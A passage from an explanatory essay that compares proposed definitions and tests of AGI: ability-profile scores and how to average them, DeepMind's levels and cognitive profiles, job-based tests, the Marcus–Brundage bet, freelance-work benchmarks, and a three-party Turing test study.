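| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling quickly, without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
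| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Many of the tasks would be easy for most adults. One is to say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. Another is to identify the main conflict in a film that the questioner showed the system last weekend. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, including calculus, but none for storing new memories. Researchers call this pattern of very high and very low abilities a jagged profile.

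In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although much stronger systems had appeared. One of GPT-5's zeros was for "adaptation", which means working out an unstated rule from feedback on right and wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra's later success at ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the best systems have improved at a similar skill. But that result doesn't give a new total score, because the games cover only a small part of the list of abilities. The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a newer system by hand, though two graders may disagree.

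### How much of the score depends on seeing and hearing

Visual and auditory processing, two of the ten abilities, are worth 20 points together. A system must also remember sounds or images, or connect information across modalities, to earn 8 of the 10 points for working memory. A machine that handled only text could therefore score at most 72 per cent, and probably less, since some of the tests of speed and memory storage also use pictures or sound.

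Under this definition, an AGI needs several modalities, but they are far from enough. New modalities also account for much of the improvement in scores. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 12 of those points came from vision, hearing and the parts of working memory that depend on them.

Under the same rule, a person blind from birth would lose all 10 points for visual processing and the 4 for visual working memory. She could score no more than 86 per cent, even though her intelligence is no less general. The definition is therefore easier to defend as a description of the full range of a sighted, hearing adult's abilities than as a list of what every general intelligence must have.

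Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. They could have left out sight and hearing for the same reason. Their tests measure what a system works out from an image, not just the quality of its camera, but a skilled joiner also works out a good deal from touch.

### Whether strengths may offset gaps

Suppose a system is perfect at nine of the ten abilities but cannot store new memories. Its simple average is:

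(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90 per cent

A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

(100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0 per cent

The average gives the share of the listed abilities that the system has. The geometric mean is based on the product of the ability scores, so it is zero if the system completely lacks any one ability, however well it does on the others.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the average because it lets strengths make up for severe weaknesses. He argues that abilities depend on one another in people, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that the weakest component often limits what a complex machine can do. He therefore considers a whole family of means, in which a number *p* sets how far strengths may compensate for gaps:

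Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With *p* = 1 this is the simple average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. For very large negative values it approaches the lowest of the ten scores. The nine-perfect system shows how much depends on the choice, and on whether its memory is absent or merely poor:

| Score for memory storage | Simple average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
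|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |

Fourati averages Mₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one value. GPT-4 gets 7 per cent on this "coherence" score and GPT-5 24 per cent. He gives GPT-5's simple average as 58 per cent, one percentage point above the figure Hendrycks and colleagues now publish.

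The 24 per cent depends partly on a technical choice. The formula is undefined for a score of zero when *p* is negative, so Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one in a million. This floor raises the geometric mean of the system with nine perfect scores from 0 to 25 per cent and gives it a coherence score of about 38 per cent. GPT-5's published scores have a geometric mean of about 15 per cent with his floor, but 39 per cent with a floor of one in a hundred. No memory test could distinguish an ability of one in a million from an ability of one in a hundred. Fourati also points out that his scores are closer than the simple averages to the models' results on two hard reasoning benchmarks, but this is weak support because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other.

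His measure does reveal gaps that an average hides. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 30 per cent and nothing else changed, its simple average would rise only from 57 to 60 per cent, but its geometric mean would rise from 15 to 54 per cent. How well the larger jump reflects the system's improvement depends on how much of its work needs lasting memory. The change might make no difference to someone using it to translate a letter but would be obvious to someone training it to run an office.

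The case of Henry Molaison counts against both extremes. After brain surgery in 1953, Molaison, an American, could form almost no lasting new memories of facts or events, but he kept an above-average IQ. A general-intelligence score of zero would be absurd for him. A score of 90 per cent would be misleading, because he needed care for the rest of his life.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of Fourati's complaint. They give almost the same example, a system that scores 90 per cent in total but has no memory storage, and say that its "amnesia" would severely limit it. They recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

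The choice of mean affects whether a machine counts as an AGI only if the pass mark is set below 100 per cent. No ability can earn more than full marks, so superhuman mathematics cannot make up for poor hearing, and every one of these means reaches 100 per cent only when all ten scores do. With a pass mark of 90 per cent, the system with no lasting memory would count as an AGI by the arithmetic mean but not by the geometric mean.

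*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores a system on each family of abilities by its worst result on any set of tests in that family. It requires the system to reach an explicit threshold in every family, rather than averaging across abilities. However, the level it labels "AGI" also requires sustained, autonomous self-improvement, which goes well beyond the common meaning of the term.

A machine with no lasting memory could pass an extended Turing test, because a judge who never returns cannot tell whether the machine keeps what it learns. The machine would still fall 10 points short of AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. For anyone who accepts their list of abilities, passing the test is therefore not sufficient for AGI.

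### Levels of AGI

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had earlier proposed a grid instead of a single threshold, in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). One axis is performance, how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a general system has to reach the standard on most tasks but can fail some.

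| Level | Standard of performance |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The Go program AlphaGo, for example, is a "virtuoso" but narrow AI, because it is superb at only one game. Morris and colleagues classed the chatbots of the time as "emerging AGI", so on their scale AGI already existed, though only at the lowest level.

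In *Levels of AGI*, Morris (2024) summarises six principles behind the grid. One is to judge a system by its capabilities, not by the processes that produce them. What a machine can do is much easier to measure than whether it "thinks", and matters more for its effects on the world. Searle's Chinese room would have the same place on the grid whether or not it understood Chinese.

Another principle restricts the required tasks to cognitive ones. Morris and colleagues hold that physical abilities make a system more general but are not a prerequisite for AGI. Robots lagged behind other AI systems in 2023, so a physical requirement would have made the date of AGI depend largely on progress in robotics. They allow that a system might need a body to acquire some kinds of knowledge. In that case, a system without one would perform poorly on cognitive tasks, so the definition would not need a separate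 physical requirement.

The general column, by contrast, includes learning. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which reprints the grid, describes that column as a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". A fluent system that could not learn would not belong in that column, however many modalities it handled.

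The grid has only two columns, narrow and general. This makes generality all or nothing, although a system can handle ten kinds of task, or a thousand. The 2024 paper adds a "broad" column between them, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* proposes several levels of generality for AI agents.

Morris and colleagues rejected the Turing test as a criterion for AGI because language models already passed some versions of it. That is a good reason to reject a test based on five minutes of casual chat, but it doesn't determine where a system that passed an extended test would go on the grid. Passing an extended test would suggest that the system matched an ordinary person on a wide range of short tasks. If the judges also taught it something new and it learned, it would fit most naturally at level 1.

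Level 2 would need more evidence. It compares the machine with people who have the relevant skill, so the standard for translation is the median translator. A Turing test compares the machine with confederates, who are not skilled at everything. If the judge asks about contract law, the machine only has to do as well as a confederate who may know no law, and doing much better might expose it. Samotsvety's version would be better evidence for level 2, because its human opponent is unusually knowledgeable and may consult experts. None of the proposed tests could establish level 5, since a machine that outperformed everyone would have to hide this to pass.

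### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

The grid does not specify which tasks to use. In March 2026 a Google DeepMind team that included Morris and Shane Legg tried to fill this gap. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) lists ten faculties drawn from psychology and neuroscience. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

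Their procedure has three steps:

1. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no developer can train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools.
3. The testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty, and plot the ten results as a profile.

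DeepMind's framework gives no overall score. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system behind humans on even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, so they do not let strengths in some faculties offset gaps in others. They are more lenient about the senses, noting in a footnote that a system may not need every modality to behave intelligently, though each additional one probably helps. A text-only machine would lose at least 28 points under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, while DeepMind's framework leaves open how much the machine's lack of sight should count.

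The two lists also differ in how they treat speed. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total score. Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

The framework is so far only a plan for measurement, and its three published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. In the announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) launched a competition on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, to build the tests the framework needs.

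### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

A person's performance on an intelligence test or in a conversation is good evidence of their other abilities only because human abilities correlate in known ways. If a machine's abilities correlate differently, the same performance may not be good evidence of its other abilities.

Repeating a list of nonsense words is hard for people because they can hold only a few in mind at once, and people who do well at such tasks tend to reason well too. A language model, however, has the whole list in its input. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text and zero for on-the-spot reasoning, a combination that would be very surprising in a person.

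*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the research on human tests, which defines the term using correlations between people's scores. Finding similar correlations among AI models would not show that the models have anything like human general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues cite work showing that many of the models' abilities rise with the computing power used in training. Bigger models could be better at everything for that reason alone, just as richer schools may have both better orchestras and better football teams.

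This objection also weakens one of Fourati's arguments. He infers that because human abilities depend on one another, a machine that lacks one must be worse at the others. If machine abilities are less closely connected, this does not follow, and he has to show directly that the missing ability matters for the tasks in question.

Defenders of the profile approach can reply, fairly convincingly, that it depends much less than a Turing test on abilities occurring together. In a Turing test, the judge infers the abilities she did not test from those she did. Evaluators using a profile test each broad ability separately, though they still have to infer each one from a limited number of tasks. Burnell and colleagues list "construct validity", whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, among the main sources of uncertainty, and recommend several tasks of different formats for each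 faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions to catch systems that do well only because they saw similar questions in training. Chollet's worry that developers can produce skill by adding training data applies to both papers' lists of abilities, but both include some tests of learning.

It is harder to decide what counts as part of the machine. Suppose a system cannot store memories in its neural network but writes notes to a file and reads them the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Their main examples are using a very long working memory in place of long-term storage and using internet search in place of reliable recall. They warn that these methods can create a brittle illusion of generality. They also warn that long inputs take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that take weeks.

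Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, regardless of how its memory works. They point out that human brains have modules too. But they recognise the awkward consequence that building a better harness around a model makes it more intelligent. They also accept that some tools spoil some tests, because a machine that looks up a historical date is showing that it can search rather than remember.

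The best way to decide whether a notes file can substitute for memory is probably to make the task harder. If the system can use last month's notes to handle this month's work about as well as a colleague who was there, it has the ability that memory gives people. If it can't find what it needs in its own files, the notes are a poor substitute. Testing this requires measuring performance over weeks, which neither a quick memory test nor a two-hour conversation can do.

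### Which humans?

"Human level" also needs a reference group, and the proposals use different ones. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to a well-educated adult, but explain that a score of 100 per cent means mastering everything on the list, not merely having a college degree. The levels framework uses people skilled at each task. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions of AGI, including a stricter one that requires a machine to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

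A standard that looks modest can exclude most people. One of DeepMind's example profiles is of a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties. If people's scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would do the same. Human abilities are positively correlated, but if scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, the figure would still be only 1 in 11. A machine can therefore fall short of "human level" on this profile and still have a better profile than most humans.

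The mathematician Majumdar (2026) takes this objection further in *The Relativity of AGI*. He argues that "human-level intelligence" cannot define AGI at all, because people differ in culture, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them. He defines generality as average performance over a stated mix of tasks, within a stated budget of time, computing power and other resources. Without a stated mix and budget, he concludes, the claim that a system is an AGI is undefined rather than false.

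The mix of tasks in a test can determine whether a system counts as an AGI. For example, a hypothetical system might succeed at 90 per cent of tasks that it can finish in one sitting and 20 per cent of tasks that require it to remember events from the previous week. It would succeed 83 per cent of the time if nine in ten tasks were of the first kind, but 55 per cent of the time if half were. If the pass mark were 70 per cent, it would count as an AGI only with the first mix.

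Majumdar is right that a precise claim needs a stated mix of tasks, but a claim without one can still be meaningful. "Tall" has no exact threshold or reference group either, and a man of seven feet is tall on any reasonable choice. Similarly, a machine that beat the median skilled adult at nearly every cognitive task would be an AGI by most definitions, and a chess program would not be one by any. Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can make a system lose its status. For an average score, however, replacing 1 per cent of the tasks changes the result by at most one percentage point, so a small change can only affect the status of systems close to the pass mark.

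The profile approach is at least explicit about its reference group and mix of tasks. In an extended Turing test, these depend on whom the organisers recruit as confederates and what the judges ask, so two panels could reach opposite verdicts on the same machine without either making a mistake. In the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, for instance, the machine's rank depends on how convincingly human the three confederates are.

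## Criteria based on doing human work

An employer cannot tell from ten separate scores whether a system could do a job, so some researchers would give it the job and look at the results. Work is varied, goes on for days and has to satisfy somebody who needs the result, which makes it harder for a system to succeed just by making a good impression. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* attributes most of the early claims that a program had passed the Turing test to unqualified judges, and recommends milestones that directly measure a system's effect on the world.

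Two hypothetical systems show how much a test based on human work can differ from a Turing test. Both get the same week's work in a small firm's accounts office. They must match a month of supplier invoices to orders, write to suppliers whose invoices are missing, handle the replies as they arrive, and give the finance director a correct summary on Friday.

- **Parlour** passes a two-hour Turing test with text, pictures and sound. In the office it starts well, but by Wednesday it has lost track of which suppliers have replied, and on Friday its totals are wrong.
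- **Ledger** does the week's work as well as a good human clerk. Any judge in a Turing test would unmask it within a minute, because it reads a forty-page contract in four seconds and admits to being an AI when anyone asks.

### From the employment test to OpenAI's charter

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the proposal. AI programs would have to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the share they could do acceptably would measure progress towards human-level AI. Nilsson gave a sample of 22 jobs from an American job bank, including paralegal, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counsellor. He expected some colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of them, and answered, "Just what do you think human-level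 AI means?" Nilsson (2008) listed the same jobs in his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, and noted that the job bank had more than 1,500.

At least eight of the 22 jobs are mainly manual, so a system without a body could do at most 14 of them, or 64 per cent. Ledger's week in the accounts office would count towards one job. Parlour would fail at that job but might do well in jobs that are mostly short conversations, such as receptionist.

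The employment test also compares one machine with a whole workforce. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, suggests setting a vocational exam for each economically important job. MIRI admits this is a bit unfair because probably no single human could pass them all, but argues that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI could train much faster. MIRI also reports that Nilsson later relaxed his test to require only that machines be able to do the jobs, since many jobs would disappear before anyone automated them, as making buggy whips did.

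According to Brynjolfsson (2022), Nilsson wrote that real human-level AI "would necessarily imply" that machines could do most of the tasks people are paid for. This makes the ability to do those tasks necessary for human-level AI, but it doesn't show that the ability is sufficient. Nilsson's wording refers to AI *programs*, so a thousand separate programs, each good at one job, could together meet the criterion without any of them being general. One of his 22 jobs is dishwasher, and dishwashing machines already do much of that work without intelligence.

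OpenAI's charter also defines AGI in terms of work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* reported on the charter in April 2018. The definition was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, although Altman's *Our principles* (2026) restated the company's mission without defining AGI.

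"Outperform" is a higher standard than Nilsson's "acceptably". "Most" is harder to interpret, because the charter doesn't specify how to measure the amount of work. Suppose a system is better than people at work that accounts for 60 per cent of paid hours but only 40 per cent of wages. It is an AGI if one counts hours but not wages. The count by wages would also change over time, since people pay less for work once machines can do it cheaply.

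### Suleyman's million dollars

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed testing an AI on a single task rather than on work across the economy. In his "modern Turing test", an AI receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* quotes an account in which the system researches an opportunity in online retail, produces blueprints for a product, finds a manufacturer and lists the product for sale.

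Suleyman complained that the original test doesn't show whether a system can plan over long periods. He predicted that within two years an AI would pass his own test by turning $100,000 into $1 million, according to *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (Fortune, June 2023). In January 2026 he still described this as a milestone to watch for, and had added that the AI must make the money legally (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*).

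His test is for what he calls "artificial capable intelligence", meaning programs that can set goals and carry out complex tasks with little human help, rather than for AGI, which he expects to come later. A tenfold profit is poor evidence of general intelligence. Most competent adults could not make one, so a failure shows little. Ledger, for example, might keep perfect accounts and still fail because nobody bought its product. Success may also depend heavily on luck. Suppose one new product in twenty returned ten times the money, regardless of who launched it. If twenty developers each entered a system, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

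### Two tests that keep Turing's judge

The AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" that does aim at AGI. It works as follows:

1. A judge designs a work assignment that lasts several days and does not reveal it in advance.
2. The test subject, which is either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom.
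3. The subject goes through a period of training, for example as a call-centre operator.
4. The subject then does the job, in this case taking calls, and receives feedback throughout.
5. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

Ng keeps Turing's judge, who can set any task, which he thinks modern benchmarks lack. Developers who know a set of questions in advance end up tuning their models to it, at least indirectly, but a judge who can set any task can find out how general a system is. Ng drops the deception, pointing out that programs in the Loebner Prize contests needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, and that most developers now want to build systems that do useful work. Ledger can therefore pass while openly being a machine, but Parlour would fail the accounts job if a judge set it.

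The training period matters as much as the length. A system that can already run a call centre has an advantage, but no developer can prepare a separate program for every job a judge might invent. This answers much of the objection that a collection of narrow programs could pass Nilsson's test.

Ng considers it reasonable to define AGI as an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and one job is still a small sample of those tasks. A system that could match skilled people in 70 per cent of remote jobs would have a 70 per cent chance of passing a test with one randomly chosen job, a 17 per cent chance of passing five in a row, and a 3 per cent chance of passing ten in a row. At three days each, ten jobs would take thirty working days, and a skilled person would have to do each job for comparison. For the same effort, Ng's test covers fewer and longer tasks than a two-hour conversation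 does.

Ng does not specify how many jobs or judges the test should use. He also does not require organisers to hide which subject is the machine, so a judge who expects AI to disappoint might mark it down. Organisers could reduce this risk by giving the judge only the finished work, though this would be difficult for telephone calls. Ng hopes a test would deflate exaggerated claims, and writes that it would be a good thing if every system fell short.

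Julian Schrittwieser, also an AI researcher, stays closer to Turing's format. In his Strong Turing Test, the judge picks the more useful answer instead of the more human one, so a machine doesn't have to hide what it does better than people. It could win every round, whereas its best expected result in a two-player Turing test is a tie.

Both proposals remove deception, but only Ng's requires days of work. Parlour could do very well in a Strong Turing Test if the judge compares single answers, because it doesn't start making mistakes until Wednesday. The judge must also be able to recognise a useful answer, which is easy for a recipe but may take an accountant several hours for a tax return.

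### Ten tasks and a bet

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, the critic of language models who later co-signed the ten-ability definition of AGI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms they published in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of that year. Both men agreed that this would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI, which is a weaker claim than calling it a definition.

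If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. On those terms, Brundage would need a chance of winning above 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91 per cent, for the bet to be worth taking for the money. However, each has promised to make his donation whoever wins, so the odds are mostly a sign of Brundage's confidence. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance.

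A panel of judges will decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, which under the terms means about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A task can count even if nobody has attempted it. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify. The panel appears to have published no rulings as of late 2026. In the table, "open" means that no clear public result settles the matter.

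| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain the plot twist | Open |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Open |
| Write engaging obituaries of newspaper quality with no invented facts | Open |
| Learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Partly met |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Open |
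| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Open |
| Write Pulitzer-standard books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Open |
| Write Oscar-standard screenplays with little or no human help | Open |
| Make Nobel-standard scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Possible; one candidate |
| Turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Partly met |

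The evidence on video games comes from ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly with one of two harnesses. Those games wait for each move, unlike many commercial games. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety still listed testing a real-time game among the jobs that a professional could do quickly but AI could not do.

The two scientific entries rest largely on one result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an unreleased model produced the proof and Astra put it into checkable form. Mathematicians were still examining it at the time. The bet's standard for checking proofs is twenty out of twenty papers from different areas, so one proof is only a start. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics,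 and the judges would have to decide whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery.

A generous judge might count the games, the proofs and the discovery in Brundage's favor, and assume that the best systems can also manage the film, the novel and the obituaries, for a total of six. The other two he needs would most likely be the legal briefs and the code, which both require reliability because a single invented case or bug is a failure. On a strict reading, none of the tasks in the table has definitely been met yet.

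The threshold also requires more than a typical person could do. Marcus and Brundage describe four of their tasks as within the reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as at the limits of the most proficient humans. A system that completed all of the first six would still have to complete two of the last four. A commenter on the announcement similarly said that the prize-level tasks verge on superintelligence. Losing the bet would therefore not rule out that AGI had been achieved.

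### What tests of real work have found

The most direct evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It consists of 240 projects, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis, that clients had paid freelancers to do on the website Upwork. The freelancers took 29 hours per project on average. An AI agent, a model that works through a task using software tools, gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

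| Date | Best system | Projects done at least as well as the freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reproduces the ranking of 10 November, in which Astra completed 20.8 per cent of projects. Two months earlier, Astra had come close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently, a system can learn unfamiliar games quickly and still fail to deliver work that a client would accept on most projects.

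Better conditions may explain part of the rise. The first agents had an hour for each project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Extra time and software alone did not help much. Claude Opus 4.5 had both and scored only about 4 per cent, according to Brand and Burnham (2026) in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*

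The human evaluators were essential. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, but the judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, while people gave it 6.3 per cent. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude. Evaluators had to open the 3D file to discover this. A judge in a Strong Turing Test who looked only at the picture could easily have chosen it as the more useful answer.

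Even a perfect score would not mean that AI could do every remote job. Brand and Burnham, in their report for the research organisation Epoch AI, note that the agent receives one complete set of instructions and hands in one result. Employees have to find out what a client wants, ask questions and respond to feedback, usually alongside several other tasks. Brand and Burnham make the same criticism of two other benchmarks, OpenAI's GDPval and APEX-Agents. In February 2026 the best systems matched or beat professionals on 74 per cent of GDPval's tasks, which take people about seven hours, and scored 30 per cent on APEX-Agents, whose tasks take about two. Brand and Burnham expect systems with high scores to shift workers towards planning, delegating and checking rather than replace whole jobs.

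Researchers also measure progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons on software tasks have risen quickly, and Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) acknowledges that a forecast made in January already looked clearly too low by early March. But the Center for AI Safety found that the measure does not fit freelance work, because success on its projects did not fall as the human time rose. Models finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet could not transcribe music, which a professional does quickly. Parlour thus has trouble in the accounts office because it has to keep track of a situation that changes while it works, and not only because a week is long.

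The required quality of work also matters, because a system could meet Nilsson's standard of "acceptably" for years before it met OpenAI's standard of "outperform". In an MIT study that Fortune (2026) reported on in April, models never had more than a 50 per cent chance of earning a "superior" grade, however long they had.

Results are similar on professional tasks with checkable outcomes. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, an undated ranking based on 122 public tasks, the best system passes 45.9 per cent and Astra 42.6 per cent. The AGI Society quotes OpenAI's own figure of 59.3 per cent for Astra on a benchmark of the same name, so differences in version or set-up may change scores by many points. Safeguards can also lower a score. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it answered itself, but only 17.6 per cent of those where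 its safety measures redirected the request to a weaker model. The first figure is the more relevant one for judging the model's capability, though an employer would care about the combined result.

### Whether profit, speed and reliability are intelligence

Critics object that work-based criteria measure the wrong thing. Of these criteria, profit is the easiest to separate from intelligence. An heir with money in an index fund may earn more in a year than a gifted historian does in a lifetime. Gizmodo mocked Suleyman's test for implying that the people who make the most money are the cleverest.

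Speed is also only loosely connected to general intelligence. If Ledger took four hours to read the contract instead of four seconds, it would understand the contract just as well, but it might no longer outperform people in the sense of OpenAI's charter. Many brilliant people are also unreliable. A mathematician who loses invoices would do as badly as Parlour in the accounts office, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence.

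Another difficulty is that machines often take over work without doing it the way people did. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who devised the proof-checking task in the bet, observes that a new technology often transforms the whole process, so measuring an AI's human-level abilities may be irrelevant to predicting how useful it will be. For example, if suppliers sent invoices in a standard format, an ordinary program could match them to orders, and the office would need neither Ledger nor a clerk.

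Defenders can reply that a week's work requires mental abilities that a short test barely measures. A clerk has to remember Monday's decisions on Thursday, notice her own mistakes, change the plan when a supplier disputes a bill, and know when to ask for help. Small errors also add up. A system that gets each of twenty dependent steps right 95 per cent of the time completes all twenty only 36 per cent of the time, if its errors are independent and it never corrects them. A person makes errors too, but she finds many of them before the week ends, which takes intelligence as well as diligence.

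The reply is convincing up to a point, but it means that testers need to find out why a system failed at work. If Parlour fails because the firm has not given it permission to email suppliers, the failure is no evidence about its intelligence. If it has full access and its own notes from Monday, and still cannot work out which suppliers have replied, it lacks an ability that almost every office worker has. The mathematician could probably do the job if she had to. Testers can tell these cases apart by removing the practical obstacles one at a time and repeating the week after each change.

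The two invented systems count against the Turing test to different degrees. Ledger shows that passing is not necessary, even if nobody ever builds it, provided that it can learn other jobs as well as it learned its current one. Parlour shows that passing is not sufficient if general intelligence includes working towards a goal for days. A forecaster also needs to know how likely a system like Parlour is in practice, and the evidence on that is incomplete. Astra comes fairly close to half of Parlour's description, since it fails at about four in five freelance projects, but nobody appears to have put it through two hours of hostile questioning by experts.

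## What imitation experiments have found

The argument that passing is sufficient for AGI assumes a machine that can seem human under hostile questioning can also do most other things people do. Experiments shorter and gentler than an extended test can already check part of this assumption. Researchers have measured how human-like many AI systems seem, and there is separate evidence of what some of those systems can do.

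### Five minutes with a person and a machine

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted by text with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which they thought was the person. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a fifteen-minute test.

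The participants in the five-minute test were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 users of Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human confederate, without learning after each round whether the verdict was right. The two groups played 1,023 rounds in all. A typical conversation with a candidate had eight messages, about four of them from the judge.

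The AI systems were GPT-4.5, the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters), GPT-4o and the 1966 program ELIZA. Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Llama with two prompts each. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and gave it useful background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

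| System | Games won, undergraduates | Games won, Prolific | Games won, both groups | Games won, fifteen-minute test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
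| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

The machine wins a game if the judge picks it as the human, so a machine that judges could not tell from a person would win half the time. With the persona, GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half its games in both groups, and Llama did not win significantly fewer than half in either. ELIZA's low score shows that the judges were not just guessing.

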